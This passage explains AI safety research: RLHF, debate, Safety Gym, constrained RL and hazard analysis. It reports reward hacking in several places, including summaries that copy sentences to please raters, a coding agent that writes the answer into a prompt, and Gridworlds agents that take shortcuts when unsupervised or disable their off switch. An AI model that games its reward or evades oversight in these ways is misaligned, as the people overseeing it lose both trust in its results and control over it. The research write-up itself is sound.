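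In RL terms, the language model is the policy, and each word or part of a word it writes is an action. Contractors read a passage with four possible continuations and chose the best. The reward model was a copy of GPT-2 with a new final layer that outputs a number instead of a word. It learned from the contractors' choices using the 2017 comparison formula, extended from two options to four. The language model was then trained to maximise the predicted reward with PPO, a newer algorithm related to TRPO.

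Left to itself, this process ruins the text. In one test without any safeguard, the model wrote strings of words such as "easily easily easily!", because they scored well with a reward function that was never meant to judge nonsense. Ziegler and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the original model:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β ln(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x))

Here x is the passage, y is the continuation and r is the reward model's score. π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training would write y, and ρ(y|x) is the probability that the original GPT-2 would. If training has made a continuation 100 times as likely, the logarithm is 4.6, and with β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.46. The researchers scaled the scores to have a standard deviation of 1 on the original model's text, so the continuation's score must be nearly half a standard deviation higher to offset that penalty.

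The average of this logarithm over everything the model writes is the KL divergence. TRPO and CPO limit the divergence only for each update, so the policy can still move far from where it started over many updates. Ziegler and colleagues measured the divergence from a fixed starting point, which keeps the model close to the kind of text the reward model has learned to judge. In some experiments they set a target for the divergence, and the software raised β when the divergence was above the target and lowered β when it was below. The Lagrangian method adjusts its penalty in much the same way. But the target limited only how unusual the text was, so a harmful sentence that GPT-2 would readily have written incurred no extra penalty.

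In two tasks, the model had to continue a passage from a novel, either in a happy tone or with vivid physical description. Contractors preferred models trained on 5,000 human choices per task to the original model 88% of the time for happiness and 86% for description. Using 20,000 choices made no clear difference. Contractors also preferred the happy model to one trained on an automatic sentiment score 77% of the time.

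### Summaries that copied

The other two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and news articles, took 60,000 choices each and went less well. The contractors preferred the model's summaries to ones written by people 96% of the time for Reddit and 84% for news, but they liked even better the summaries from a simple program that copied the first three sentences.

The model had also learned to copy. In the table, "supervised" means training on summaries written by people. The researchers judged accuracy themselves, on 30 summaries of each kind.

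| Model | Sentences copied whole (Reddit / news) | Accurate summaries (Reddit / news) |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 4% / 8% | 6 / 6 of 30 |
| Supervised | 3% / 16% | 8 / 19 of 30 |
| Human feedback | 71% / 98% | 26 / 29 of 30 |
| Supervised, then human feedback | 6% / 30% | 11 / 20 of 30 |

Copying is a good way to avoid saying anything false, and the instructions penalised inaccuracy but not copying. The model was also fairly selective about what it copied. It took its first three words from the start of a Reddit post 28% of the time, but almost never when the post began with a greeting such as "hi" or "hello".

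Contractors preferred copied sentences to summaries written by people, even though the researchers found the human summaries accurate and better at conveying the main point, so accuracy alone does not explain the preference. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that contractors who wanted to work fast were just checking whether a summary copied the source. A researcher and a contractor picked the same option out of four about 40% of the time, compared with about 60% for two researchers and 25% for random guessing.

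As with the robot hand, the problem was in people's choices. But a person can judge a summary of a Reddit post with a little care. Amplification and debate help with tasks that are too hard for the judge, so they would not have fixed mistakes people made by reading too quickly.

Continuous feedback, the remedy that had worked in Atari, made quality control harder. The summarising model did best when contractors kept judging its latest output, but they had to answer within about half an hour. The reward model might therefore learn from a careless worker's answers before the quality checks caught that person.

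### The sign error

One night, a programming error reversed the sign of the reward for the happy-text task. This would normally have produced gibberish, because it would have turned the penalty for drifting into a bonus. But the same error also reversed the sign of the penalty itself, so the two reversals cancelled out and drifting was still penalized. The model therefore trained to write fluent English text that people would like as little as possible.

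The instructions had told contractors to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text. The model soon wrote only that kind of text, even when the opening passage was innocent. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished. They suggested a mechanism like the cord that any Toyota factory worker can pull to stop the production line. With it, a contractor who noticed the problem could have stopped the training.

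The output was so bad because the reward model had learned quite well what people found offensive. The reward combined everything into a single number, so one wrong sign meant the language model was rewarded for text it should have been penalized for. A separate cost function, which other researchers later added for language models, might have kept the correct sign.

### From summaries to instructions

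A year later, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues fixed much of what had gone wrong with the summaries in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). The team, led by Christiano, stopped collecting judgements continuously. Instead, they sent contractors large batches to judge and retrained the models between batches. They also gave contractors detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and regularly told them how they were doing. Contractors now agreed with researchers on 77% of comparisons between two summaries, about as often as researchers agreed with each other (73%).

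Contractors preferred summaries by a model with 1.3 billion parameters to those written by Reddit users 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large that had learned only from examples, the figure was 43%. Some of the gain came from writing longer summaries, but after a correction for length, contractors still preferred the summaries of a 6.7-billion-parameter model about 65% of the time. The same method gave much better results once the researchers took more care in working with the contractors. Stiennon and colleagues say that they were motivated partly by long-term concerns about misaligned AI, and that mistakes would become subtler and more dangerous as systems took on more important work.

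*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the method from summaries to almost anything a customer might ask. Forty contractors first wrote examples of good answers, which the researchers used to train GPT-3, a much larger successor to GPT-2. The contractors then ranked the model's answers, and the researchers trained a reward model to predict those rankings. Finally, they used PPO to train GPT-3 to give answers that the reward model scored highly. Schulman, Alex Ray and Christiano were among the co-authors.

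Contractors preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to the original GPT-3 85% of the time when both had 175 billion parameters. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the full-sized GPT-3. On tasks such as summarising a given text, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues specify that they had aligned the model to the preferences of their contractors and researchers, not to "human values" in general.

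### Preference learning and debate in 2026

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of the statistics involved, calls the method a central framework for aligning language models. The survey still builds on the 2017 paper's model of paired comparisons. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimisation, train the language model on the comparisons directly, without a separate reward model. In others, an AI system makes the comparisons.

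Human judgement is now one source of reward among several. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes how developers train models on mathematics and code by checking answers automatically. For open-ended tasks, they may write a list of criteria and have another language model score each answer against it. The result then depends heavily on how well that model judges, so the question of whether people are competent judges now applies to models too.

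Debate is still mainly a research topic, although *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) counts it among the main approaches to scalable oversight. Some theoretical work has moved away from the PSPACE argument. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that the theory should focus on what systems can learn.

Researchers have now run the kind of experiments Irving and Askell wanted, with AI systems as the debaters. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41% to 58%. When weaker language models acted as judges, debate helped in some settings and reduced accuracy in others, as one would expect if debate only helps judges above some threshold of ability. The results for model judges matter because people are too slow and expensive to judge every debate in a large training run, so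 models would have to judge some of them.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that models trained through debate exploit an AI judge's mistakes less. It leaves to future work the "fuzzy" tasks whose answers cannot be checked automatically, which OpenAI's researchers had in mind in 2018.

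## 2019: Safety Gym and what it showed about constrained learning

While some of OpenAI's safety researchers were applying preference learning to text, others kept working on simulated robots and cost limits. In his thesis, Achiam lists Alex Ray, Christy Dennison, Ethan Knight and Adam Stooke as his colleagues on OpenAI's Safe Exploration team. Stooke was also at Berkeley, and Ray had co-authored OpenAI's 2018 work on training a robot hand. Achiam also thanks Amodei for challenging him to discard broken ideas and accept experimental results. He soon had to do this with CPO, the algorithm he had introduced in 2017.

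In November 2019, Ray, Achiam and Amodei published the team's main paper, *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Most successes of RL had come in simulators, where mistakes did no harm. The three researchers expected that some tasks, especially those involving people, would be too hard to simulate well, so developers would start training agents in the real world. But each paper on safe exploration used its own environments and safety measures, which made methods hard to compare.

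Ray and colleagues proposed constrained RL as the standard way to state the problem. They also released Safety Gym, a set of simulated environments, and compared five algorithms on it.

OpenAI's announcement, *Safety Gym* (2019), explains the case for constraints with the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. In ordinary RL, the designer has to guess the right fine before training starts. In constrained RL, the designer chooses an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm raises the fine until the car meets that rate. Ray and colleagues add that even a fine that eventually produces safe driving does not control how many collisions happen during training.

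### Robots, tasks and hazards

Safety Gym has three robots. Point slides on a flat surface, with one control for turning and one for moving forwards or backwards. Car has two wheels that it drives separately, so it must coordinate them even to go straight. Doggo has four legs with three controls each. The designers balanced Doggo so that random movements don't make it fall over.

Each robot can have one of three tasks. In Goal it drives to a marked spot, in Button it presses the highlighted button among several, and in Push it moves a box to a marked spot. As soon as it succeeds, a new target appears. The robot earns a small reward for getting closer to the target and a larger one for reaching it.

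Various objects get in the way:

| Object | What it is | Unsafe behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A circle on the floor that does not block the robot | Entering it |
| Vase | A small block that stands for something fragile | Touching or moving it |
| Pillar | A fixed obstacle | Touching it |
| Button | A button other than the highlighted one | Pressing it |
| Gremlin | An object that moves around quickly | Touching it |

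Safety Gym reports the cost separately from the reward. In the standard environments, the cost is 1 for each time step in which the robot does something unsafe and 0 otherwise. The researcher chooses the cost limit.

Each combination of robot and task has one version with few hazards (level 1) and one with many (level 2), which makes 18 environments. Nine more have no hazards, so researchers can check whether an algorithm can learn the task at all. The robot detects objects with a coarse sensor similar to lidar. The software rearranges the objects at the start of every run, so a robot can't succeed by memorising one safe route, a concern that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had raised.

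### Counting harm over the whole of training

A robot that crashes constantly while learning and drives perfectly afterwards would do very well on a test of its final behaviour. Ray and colleagues therefore report three numbers for each algorithm: the final policy's return, its cost per run, and the cost rate, which covers the whole of training:

cost rate = total cost during training / total number of time steps

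Suppose two robots each train for 10 million time steps, or 10,000 runs of 1,000 steps, with a cost limit of 25 per run. The first robot averages a cost of 100 per run in the first half of training and 20 in the second half. The second robot averages 25 throughout. Both end within the limit. Although the first robot looks safer at the end, it has spent 600,000 steps doing something unsafe, compared with 250,000 for the second, so its cost rate over all of training is 0.06 instead of 0.025.

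The cost rate includes harm that stays within the limit, because a collision does the same damage whether or not the designer has allowed for it. Ray and colleagues concede that the measure has faults. Over a very long run, a bad start can have little effect on the average, and a robot whose cost varies widely can have the same cost rate as a steady one.

They used the limit of 25 in all their experiments with constrained algorithms. This limit is generous, since even the steadier robot in this example does something unsafe on 250,000 time steps. That doesn't matter for comparing algorithms in a simulator, but robots in a factory would need a far lower limit.

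### A penalty that adjusts itself

The simplest algorithms tested with a cost limit use the Lagrangian method, the main alternative to CPO in 2017. This method adjusts the penalty ν after each batch of experience. With a limit d of 25, a measured cost per run J_C of 40 and a learning rate α of 0.01, ν rises by α(J_C − d) = 0.01 × 15 = 0.15, for example from 0.50 to 0.65. The agent then trains on its reward minus 0.65 times its cost. If the cost then falls to 20, ν falls by 0.05, to 0.60.

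Ray and colleagues added this penalty to two standard algorithms, TRPO and PPO. They compared these versions with CPO and with plain TRPO and PPO, which ignore the cost. Point and Car trained for 10 million time steps and Doggo for 100 million.

### CPO loses to the simpler method

The table shows averages over all 18 environments, as a share of plain PPO's figures. "Excess cost" is how far the final policy's cost exceeds the limit.

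| Algorithm | Return | Excess cost | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO with Lagrangian penalty | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO with Lagrangian penalty | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The Lagrangian algorithms almost eliminated the excess cost, but they earned only a quarter to a third of plain PPO's return. CPO earned much more, but its excess cost was still more than half of PPO's. Ray and colleagues rank any agent that breaks the limit below any agent that meets it, so CPO clearly lost to the Lagrangian algorithms. This contradicted Achiam's own earlier result, and OpenAI described it as "overturning a previous result in the field".

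CPO and the Lagrangian version of TRPO both build on TRPO, so they make the fairest comparison:

| Environments | TRPO with penalty: return / excess | CPO: return / excess |
|---|---|---|
| Point | 0.57 / 0.01 | 1.01 / 0.35 |
| Car | 0.37 / 0.02 | 0.79 / 0.36 |
| Doggo | 0.05 / 0.02 | 0.55 / 1.07 |
| Level 1 | 0.51 / 0.02 | 0.95 / 0.76 |
| Level 2 | 0.15 / 0.01 | 0.62 / 0.43 |

None of these algorithms trained Doggo to walk to its targets and avoid hazards at the same time. With plain RL it learned to reach them, but with the penalty it stayed within the limit and achieved almost nothing. CPO exceeded the limit by slightly more than plain PPO did.

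Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's failure to errors in its approximations. CPO's estimate of the next policy's cost stayed within the limit as intended, so Achiam concludes in his thesis that the estimate itself was wrong.

An error of this kind can persist because CPO calculates its penalty from scratch at every update. If its estimate is always 3 too low, CPO will aim for a cost of 25 and get 28 every time. The Lagrangian method measures the cost instead of predicting it. At a cost of 28, it raises ν by 0.03, and it keeps raising ν after every batch until the excess is gone. This probably explains much of why the cruder method stayed within its cost limits more reliably.

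The comparison has some weaknesses. It used only three training runs per environment, and the researchers tuned each type of algorithm by hand without claiming to have found its best settings. They also left out the network that had given CPO a safety margin in 2017. But CPO had nearly met its limits that year even without the margin, so its absence is unlikely to explain an excess this large. Ray and colleagues infer that the new environments are harder.

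### Why the penalty oscillates

With the Lagrangian method, the cost usually settled at the limit, but could swing above and below it for a long time first. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) reports swings or overshoots in most Safety Gym environments and explains them with control theory, the branch of engineering used to design thermostats and autopilots.

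The penalty ν is a running total of past excesses. It grows while the cost is above the limit, so it peaks just as the cost returns to the limit. By then it is too high, and it pushes the cost well below the limit. It then shrinks while the cost stays low, until it is too weak to stop the next rise. Engineers call this integral control, and slow swings are a typical sign of bad tuning.

Stooke and colleagues add two terms:

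ν = K_I × (running total of J_C − d) + K_P × (J_C − d) + K_D × (latest rise in J_C)

As in the ordinary Lagrangian method, ν becomes 0 if the formula gives a negative number. K_I plays the same role as the learning rate α. The proportional term, with strength K_P, responds to the present excess, so it disappears as soon as the cost is back at the limit. The derivative term, with strength K_D, responds to rises in cost but not falls, even when the cost is below the limit. Together the three terms make a PID controller, which is widely used in engineering.

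A made-up example shows what the proportional term does. Suppose the pursuit of reward raises a robot's cost by 4 at every update, and a penalty of ν lowers it by 10ν, so a penalty of 0.4 would keep the cost steady. The cost starts at its limit of 25 with no penalty, K_I is 0.01, and K_P is either 0 or 0.05.

| Update | Integral term only: cost (ν) | With proportional term: cost (ν) |
|---|---|---|
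| 0 | 25.0 (0.00) | 25.0 (0.00) |
| 5 | 37.8 (0.47) | 29.6 (0.48) |
| 10 | 24.6 (0.80) | 26.2 (0.44) |
| 15 | 12.2 (0.32) | 25.2 (0.41) |
| 20 | 25.8 (0.01) | 25.0 (0.40) |

With only the integral term, the cost is back at the limit after 10 updates, but the penalty is then twice what it should be. After 20 updates, the robot is almost back where it started and the cycle repeats. With the proportional term added, the cost peaks at about 31 and then settles.

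The general argument uses a result that John Platt and Alan Barr published in 1988. If x is the list of the network's parameters and g(x) is the cost minus the limit, then under the ordinary Lagrangian method x moves approximately like a weight on a spring:

acceleration of x + A × (velocity of x) + α g(x)∇g = 0

Here ∇g is the direction in which the cost rises fastest. The matrix A acts like friction, and when it is weak, the weight oscillates for a long time. The proportional term replaces A with A + β∇g∇gᵀ, where β is the term's strength. The added part is never negative in any direction, so it never reduces the friction. The derivation assumes smooth, continuous training without noise, so it explains the oscillations but does not guarantee that they will stop in practice.

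### What the extra terms gained

Stooke and colleagues tested their method with PPO in four Safety Gym environments, covering all three robots. They totaled the excess cost over all of training for values of K_I from 0.0001 to 1. In all four environments, the proportional term reduced this total whenever K_I was below about 0.1. The size of the reduction depended on K_I, so they reported it as curves, with each point averaged over four runs.

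A high K_I also removed the swings, even without the proportional term. But the penalty then jumped between extremes from one update to the next, so the agent had little chance to learn its task and its return fell. In the hardest Goal environment for Doggo, the proportional term allowed combinations of high return and low excess cost that the ordinary method did not reach at any value of K_I.

To test the derivative term, the researchers raised the cost limit partway through training, in one case from 10 to 35. The cost jumped past the new limit without the term but rose gradually with it. The slower rise would give someone monitoring a real system more time to step in.

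If a designer multiplies all rewards by 10, the best policy stays the same, but the penalty must be ten times as large to have the same effect. Stooke and colleagues therefore also rescaled the cost's influence on each update to match that of the reward. Training then went almost identically whether they multiplied the rewards by 0.1, 1 or 10.

They describe their results as a new state of the art on Safety Gym, but they raised the original limit of 25 to 50 for the Doggo environment with the best results and to 200 for another. A limit of 200 allows Doggo to do something unsafe in one time step out of five. Doggo's difficulties under a strict limit therefore remained.

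*Saute RL* (2022) was less favourable to the PID method, finding no significant difference between it and the ordinary Lagrangian version of TRPO, even after a lot of tuning. When a car learned to drive to a goal, the average cost per run during training was 13.7 with PID and 16.7 without, but the worst 1% of runs had costs of at least 83 with PID and 64 without. CPO's average was also 16.7, so its disadvantage in Safety Gym does not appear in every test.

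*Saute RL* introduces a method that had an average cost of only 0.2 on the same task, with a similar score for driving. The method aims to keep every run within the cost limit, whereas CPO and the Lagrangian methods limit only the average cost.

### AI Safety Gridworlds

Two years before Safety Gym, DeepMind released a much broader set of safety tests. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents eight safety problems, each as one or two small games on a board of at most 10 by 10 squares. The researchers chose the problems with very powerful future systems in mind. They regard the games as minimal checks, since an algorithm that behaves unsafely on a tiny board is unlikely to behave safely in the real world.

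Each game has a reward function that the agent sees and a hidden performance function that measures what the designer wants. The two differ in half of the games. One game recreates the boat race from CoastRunners. The agent earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow square in the right direction, so it can score by stepping back and forth over one arrow. In another, the agent loses 30 points for taking a shortcut, but only when a supervisor is present. In a third, a box is in the agent's way. According to *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), pushing the box into a corner, where it gets permanently stuck, earns a reward of 45 but a performance score of 35. The detour that avoids this scores 43 on both.

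Leike and colleagues tested two standard RL algorithms, A2C and Rainbow. Both learned to step back and forth in the boat race, take the shortcut when unsupervised, and push the box into the corner. A2C also learned to press a button that disabled its off switch. Rainbow did not learn to avoid interruption, as theory had predicted for algorithms of its type.

In the other four problems, the reward is correct, but something makes it hard to earn safely. Only one of the four is about safe exploration. In it, a robot that is not waterproof has to cross an island, and it always receives its distance from the water. Both algorithms learned the route, but each stepped into the water more than 100 times first, because neither could use the distance information.

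*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists both Gridworlds and Safety Gym as benchmarks, but they test different abilities. Safety Gym gives the agent a correct cost signal for everything that counts as unsafe, and tests whether an algorithm can keep that cost within a limit while a robot learns a fairly hard task. Much of Gridworlds tests whether an agent behaves well when its signals are wrong or incomplete. An algorithm could do perfectly in Safety Gym and still push the box into the corner in Gridworlds, because nothing in the reward discourages it.

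Leike and colleagues argue that problems with a wrong reward deserve higher priority. An agent has a reason to overcome obstacles to earning its reward, so more capable agents should get better at this without special effort. But an agent has no reason to correct a reward that is wrong. This argument is weaker for safe exploration, because the accidents an agent learns from have still happened.

Google DeepMind archived the Gridworlds code in July 2023, but researchers have since used the games to test language models. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications* uses five of them, along with five versions set in office work, such as moving a database or handling support tickets. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) presents the boards to models as text and tells them which actions they can take, but not the goal or what counts as safe.

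### Safety Gym and real systems

In 2019 OpenAI expected developers would one day measure the safety of AI systems as routinely as their performance, and thought governments might use such measurements to set standards. Safety Gym was a long way from this. Ray and colleagues based its hazards on problems in robotics but did not try to simulate those problems exactly.

"Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning" also identifies a limitation of all the algorithms tested. They learn only from recent experience, so they have to keep having accidents to retain information about them. The paper describes agents that store past experience or learn a model of the world as more promising.

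By 2021 Achiam was blunter, writing that Safety Gym is useful for checking whether a learning algorithm works well, but not for judging whether a system is safe to deploy. Its hazards are crude and do not represent the wide range of dangers in other fields. He added that even the best constrained algorithm will not make a question-answering system give correct medical advice unless someone has first assembled correct medical data and ways to test the answers.

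Mike Cook, an AI researcher at Queen Mary University of London, also had doubts. He told VentureBeat, for its article *The limitations of AI safety tools*, that Safety Gym felt like "maybe wishful thinking". That is a fair criticism of the hope of certifying real systems. But Safety Gym worked as a test of algorithms, because it exposed a weakness in CPO that the simpler tasks of 2017 had not revealed.

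OpenAI no longer maintains Safety Gym, and the project notes on Ecosyste.ms' *Safety Gym* page describe the code as an archive with no updates expected. Its main successor is Safety-Gymnasium, from the PKU-Alignment group at Peking University. RepositoryStats' *PKU-Alignment / safety-gymnasium* dates the project to January 2023 and lists it as a benchmark at that year's NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Safety-Gymnasium has had 12 releases, but by June 2026 its code had not changed for more than a year, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Safety-Gymnasium* page.

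Researchers have also recorded data from these environments. DSRL, a collection on GitHub, contains 38 datasets from Safety-Gymnasium and two other simulators. An agent can learn from these recordings without acting, so it does no harm while learning, although making the recordings required driving the robots into the hazards.

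## 2019 to 2026: Do constraints help with alignment?

Safety Gym measured how well algorithms keep to a limit that someone has already specified. In the same 2019 paper, Ray and colleagues also argued that designers should state safety requirements as constraints, which they thought would help with alignment as well as safe exploration. Achiam repeated the argument almost word for word in his 2021 thesis, but left out an admission that not everyone regards constrained RL as a key part of safety. Amodei, who had helped develop preference learning, co-authored the 2019 paper, so the argument had support beyond Achiam.

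### Why a limit is easier to set than a penalty

Ray and colleagues start from engineering practice. Engineers make a system safe by keeping it away from hazards, the conditions that lead to harm. Such requirements usually have a threshold. Once a robot is a safe distance from people, doubling that distance does not make it usefully safer. A cost limit can express this threshold, but a weighted sum of goals cannot.

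A penalty is harder to choose, because no formula turns a safety requirement into the right number before training starts. Suppose the factory robot travels at speed v. In a week it makes 100v deliveries, worth 1 point each, and hits the shelves v² times. With a penalty of ν per collision, training maximises

100v − νv²

which is highest when v = 50/ν. The factory will accept one collision a week.

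| Deliveries per week | What the designer sets | Best speed | Collisions per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100v | Penalty of 25 | 2 | 4 |
| 100v | Penalty of 50 | 1 | 1 |
| 200v | Penalty of 50 | 2 | 4 |
| 100v or 200v | Limit of 1 collision | 1 | 1 |

A penalty of 50 works at first, but the designer needs both formulas to calculate it, and people tend to use RL when they don't know them. If the factory then widens its doors and the robot makes twice as many deliveries at any given speed, the old penalty allows four collisions a week. The limit still works, because the Lagrangian method would automatically raise the penalty to 100.

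Sometimes no fixed penalty gives the best result. In the earlier example, the factory robot could earn 0.35 on a short route with an expected cost of 0.3, or 0.12 on a long route with an expected cost of 0.02. With a penalty below about 0.82 it should always take the short route, and with a higher one, always the long route. If the expected cost is limited to 0.1, the best policy takes the short route on 29% of runs, but a fixed penalty never makes that mixture better than both pure choices.

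Ray and colleagues also want constraints to control harm during training. That works only if the algorithm stays within the limit throughout training, and even the Lagrangian algorithms sometimes exceeded it in Safety Gym.

The argument about setting the number is stronger, though it doesn't cover every case. If a broken shelf costs $200 and the factory is happy to pay that whenever the extra deliveries are worth more, the designer knows the right penalty, and any limit on broken shelves would be arbitrary. People rarely weigh injuries against deliveries in this way.

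### The objection that constraints only move the problem

Someone still has to write the cost function, and may forget something like the fire exit. Ray and colleagues raised the objection that constrained RL may be "simply moving the alignment problem around instead of solving it". Some alignment researchers regard a constraint as part of the objective, written differently.

Ray and colleagues reply that designers don't have to write costs by hand. If a network can learn a reward from human comparisons, another network can learn a cost the same way. They conjecture that separating rewards from costs would make safety requirements easier to learn and to carry over to new tasks, and would make agents meet them more reliably.

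They reason that a learning algorithm usually needs less data when its designer builds in something true about the problem. They think one such truth is that behaviour divides into "do"s and "don't"s. A reward learned for assembling widgets may be of little use for assembling doodads, but "do not physically strike a human" applies to both jobs.

| Claim | Support in the 2019 paper |
|---|---|
| Designers cannot read the right penalty off a safety requirement | Argued, and backed by experiments with fixed penalties |
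| Constraints can control harm during training | Argued, if an algorithm can satisfy them throughout |
| Networks can learn costs from people, as they learn rewards | Argued by analogy with reward learning |
| Separate costs are easier to learn and to transfer | Conjectured |
| Agents meet separate safety requirements more robustly | Conjectured |

The reply answers only part of the objection. With a learned cost, the designer does not have to list every harm, but the people who compare clips still have to notice the harm. They can miss things, as they did when a simulated hand only seemed to grasp its object.

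The example about striking people is also close to a best case, because the rule stays the same from job to job. Even then, a network that learned it from factory cameras might fail to recognise a person lying on a kitchen floor. Other prohibitions change with the task. A ban on cutting human skin makes sense for an assembly robot but would stop a surgical robot from doing its job.

### What other engineers know about safety

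Achiam ends his thesis by complaining that, in his experience, most AI safety researchers don't know the vocabulary that nuclear, chemical and aerospace engineers share. A loss is harm that has happened. A hazard is a condition likely to lead to a loss if nobody controls it. Risk combines how severe an incident would be with how often it is likely to happen, and a safety requirement is a condition the system must meet before engineers consider a risk controlled.

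These engineers also schedule safety work throughout a system's life, from early hazard analysis to checks that the finished system does what its makers claim. They treat safety as a property of the whole system, since two parts that each work properly can still be dangerous together. Achiam describes their standards as "written in blood". He thinks that AI researchers who ignore these standards will waste effort reinventing them, and that avoidable accidents will happen in the meantime.

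He criticises alignment researchers more sharply. He writes that some of them have concluded that because it is hard to specify an AI system's behaviour correctly, the old methods of specification probably won't apply and people should ignore them. He admits that few hold this view outright but says weaker forms of it are common. He names nobody, so his claim is hard to check.

Alignment researchers had good reasons to distrust hand-written specifications. Saunders and colleagues wrote in 2017 that hand-coded rules for preventing dangerous actions don't scale to complex settings with many kinds of accidents. Ray and colleagues also acknowledge that a written specification may leave out some unsafe behaviour or accidentally reward it. Such gaps are more serious in a system trained with RL than in a fixed device like a pressure valve, because RL strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, including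 behaviour that exploits a gap.

*Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026*, an account of a research meeting, gives a recent example. One speaker had asked a coding agent to improve the prompt for a toy planning program. The agent wrote the answer into the prompt, so the planner could not get it wrong. The speaker attributed this to developers training models on goals that a computer can score, at the expense of the goals people care about, which nobody knows how to score. A hazard analyst could list "the agent cheats on the test" as a hazard, but would still need a way to detect cheating in tasks without a known answer.

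The two positions are compatible. Hazard analysis helps people decide what a system must not do, and alignment researchers look for ways to make a trained system comply when people cannot specify the requirement exactly.

### A hazard analysis of Codex

Achiam then helped to apply systems safety at OpenAI. With Khlaaf, Mishkin and two others, he co-wrote *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (2022), which examined Codex, a GPT model that OpenAI had trained further on public code from GitHub. Programmers could use Codex through GitHub's Copilot assistant or OpenAI's own interface.

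In a traditional risk assessment, engineers already know roughly what a machine can do and how it fails. Khlaaf and colleagues did not know this about Codex, so they tested its abilities first. Codex could usually keep track of two or three related variables but struggled with four or more. It did badly at code that runs several processes at once, and it could not design a program with several modules.

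They then looked for hazards from six sources, including how people might use Codex, the product's design, the law and the economy. Another was alignment, in the sense of doing what users intend.

Each hazard gets a number for severity, from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor), and a letter for probability, from A (frequent) to E (improbable). The combination determines what the company should do. Khlaaf and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified sample:

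| Hazard | Initial rating | Some of the controls | Rating with controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile groups use Codex to build weapons or other safety-critical systems | 1E: acceptable with management review | Limits on how much code a user can generate | 3E: acceptable with management review |
| Codex writes code that discriminates between groups of people | 2B: unacceptable, stop operations | Usage policies, blocked completions, better data | 2C: undesirable, senior management decides |
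| Codex continues buggy code with more bugs | 2B: unacceptable, stop operations | Tools that check code, targeted training | 2C: undesirable, senior management decides |

Khlaaf and colleagues classify the third hazard under alignment. A programmer wants working code, but Codex tends to continue in the style of what it is given, including any mistakes. The researchers also list code that looks correct but doesn't do what the user asked. These are ordinary product defects as well as alignment failures, and the same table can cover them alongside discrimination and weapons.

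The ratings are less exact than they look, because Khlaaf and colleagues had too little data to calculate probabilities and judged them from descriptions such as "remote" and "occasional". In the weapons example, the controls reduce the severity, from a rating of 1 to 3, but a limit on usage seems more likely to make the event rarer than less deadly. The low probability also depends on Codex's weakness at large programs, and Khlaaf and colleagues warn that this risk may grow as the model improves.

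The severity scale also has a ceiling, since Category 1 covers a death, a permanent total disability and anything worse. That suits a coding assistant, but an analyst comparing one death with a million would need more categories.

### Teaching a network what to block

In 2017, Saunders and colleagues had a person block an Atari agent's catastrophic actions and trained a second network, the Blocker, to take over from the person. Their experiment partly tested the later conjectures, because the Blocker learned prohibitions separately from the reward.

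The person replaced each blocked action with a safe one, and the agent received a penalty. The researchers first set the Blocker to stop nearly every doubtful action, then relaxed it until the agent could learn the game.

The Blocker worked well with new agents. Saunders and colleagues tested it in Pong, where the catastrophe was moving the paddle into a forbidden zone near the bottom of the screen. They trained the Blocker while a person supervised one agent, then used it with agents that had different networks or a different learning algorithm, and with one they had previously rewarded for entering the zone. It stopped every catastrophe, and all the agents still mastered the game. But the game and the forbidden zone stayed the same, so this is little evidence that the Blocker would work on other tasks.

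In Road Runner, a player who dies at the right moment on the first level can repeat part of it, which earns more points than playing the harder second level. After 16 million frames, one agent exploited this by dying in the top right corner of the screen in a way that an early Blocker had not learned to recognise. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the training labels, and the death rate fell from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001, compared with 0.005 for an agent with no Blocker.

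The agents that only lost points for catastrophes kept causing them, even though in Pong the penalty was 46 points larger than the best score the agents achieved. To check that forgetting was the cause, the researchers measured how often a trained agent attempted a catastrophe. It attempted about one every 80 games with learning switched on, and none when they switched learning off and made it always choose its most probable action.

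This is good evidence for enforcing a prohibition outside the agent, but weaker evidence for constrained RL as OpenAI practised it. The Lagrangian method and CPO also work by changing what the agent learns, so their agents could forget in the same way.

A separate Blocker needs a lot of human time, which Saunders and colleagues estimate as

time = seconds per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

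For Pong this was 0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds, or a little over four hours. The 166 was low because an untrained agent makes mistakes constantly. An agent that had learned to avoid the zone would attempt a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 observations, and people would have to watch for 110 days to teach the same lesson. So the safer an agent is, the longer people have to wait for examples of what it must not do.

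### Safe RLHF

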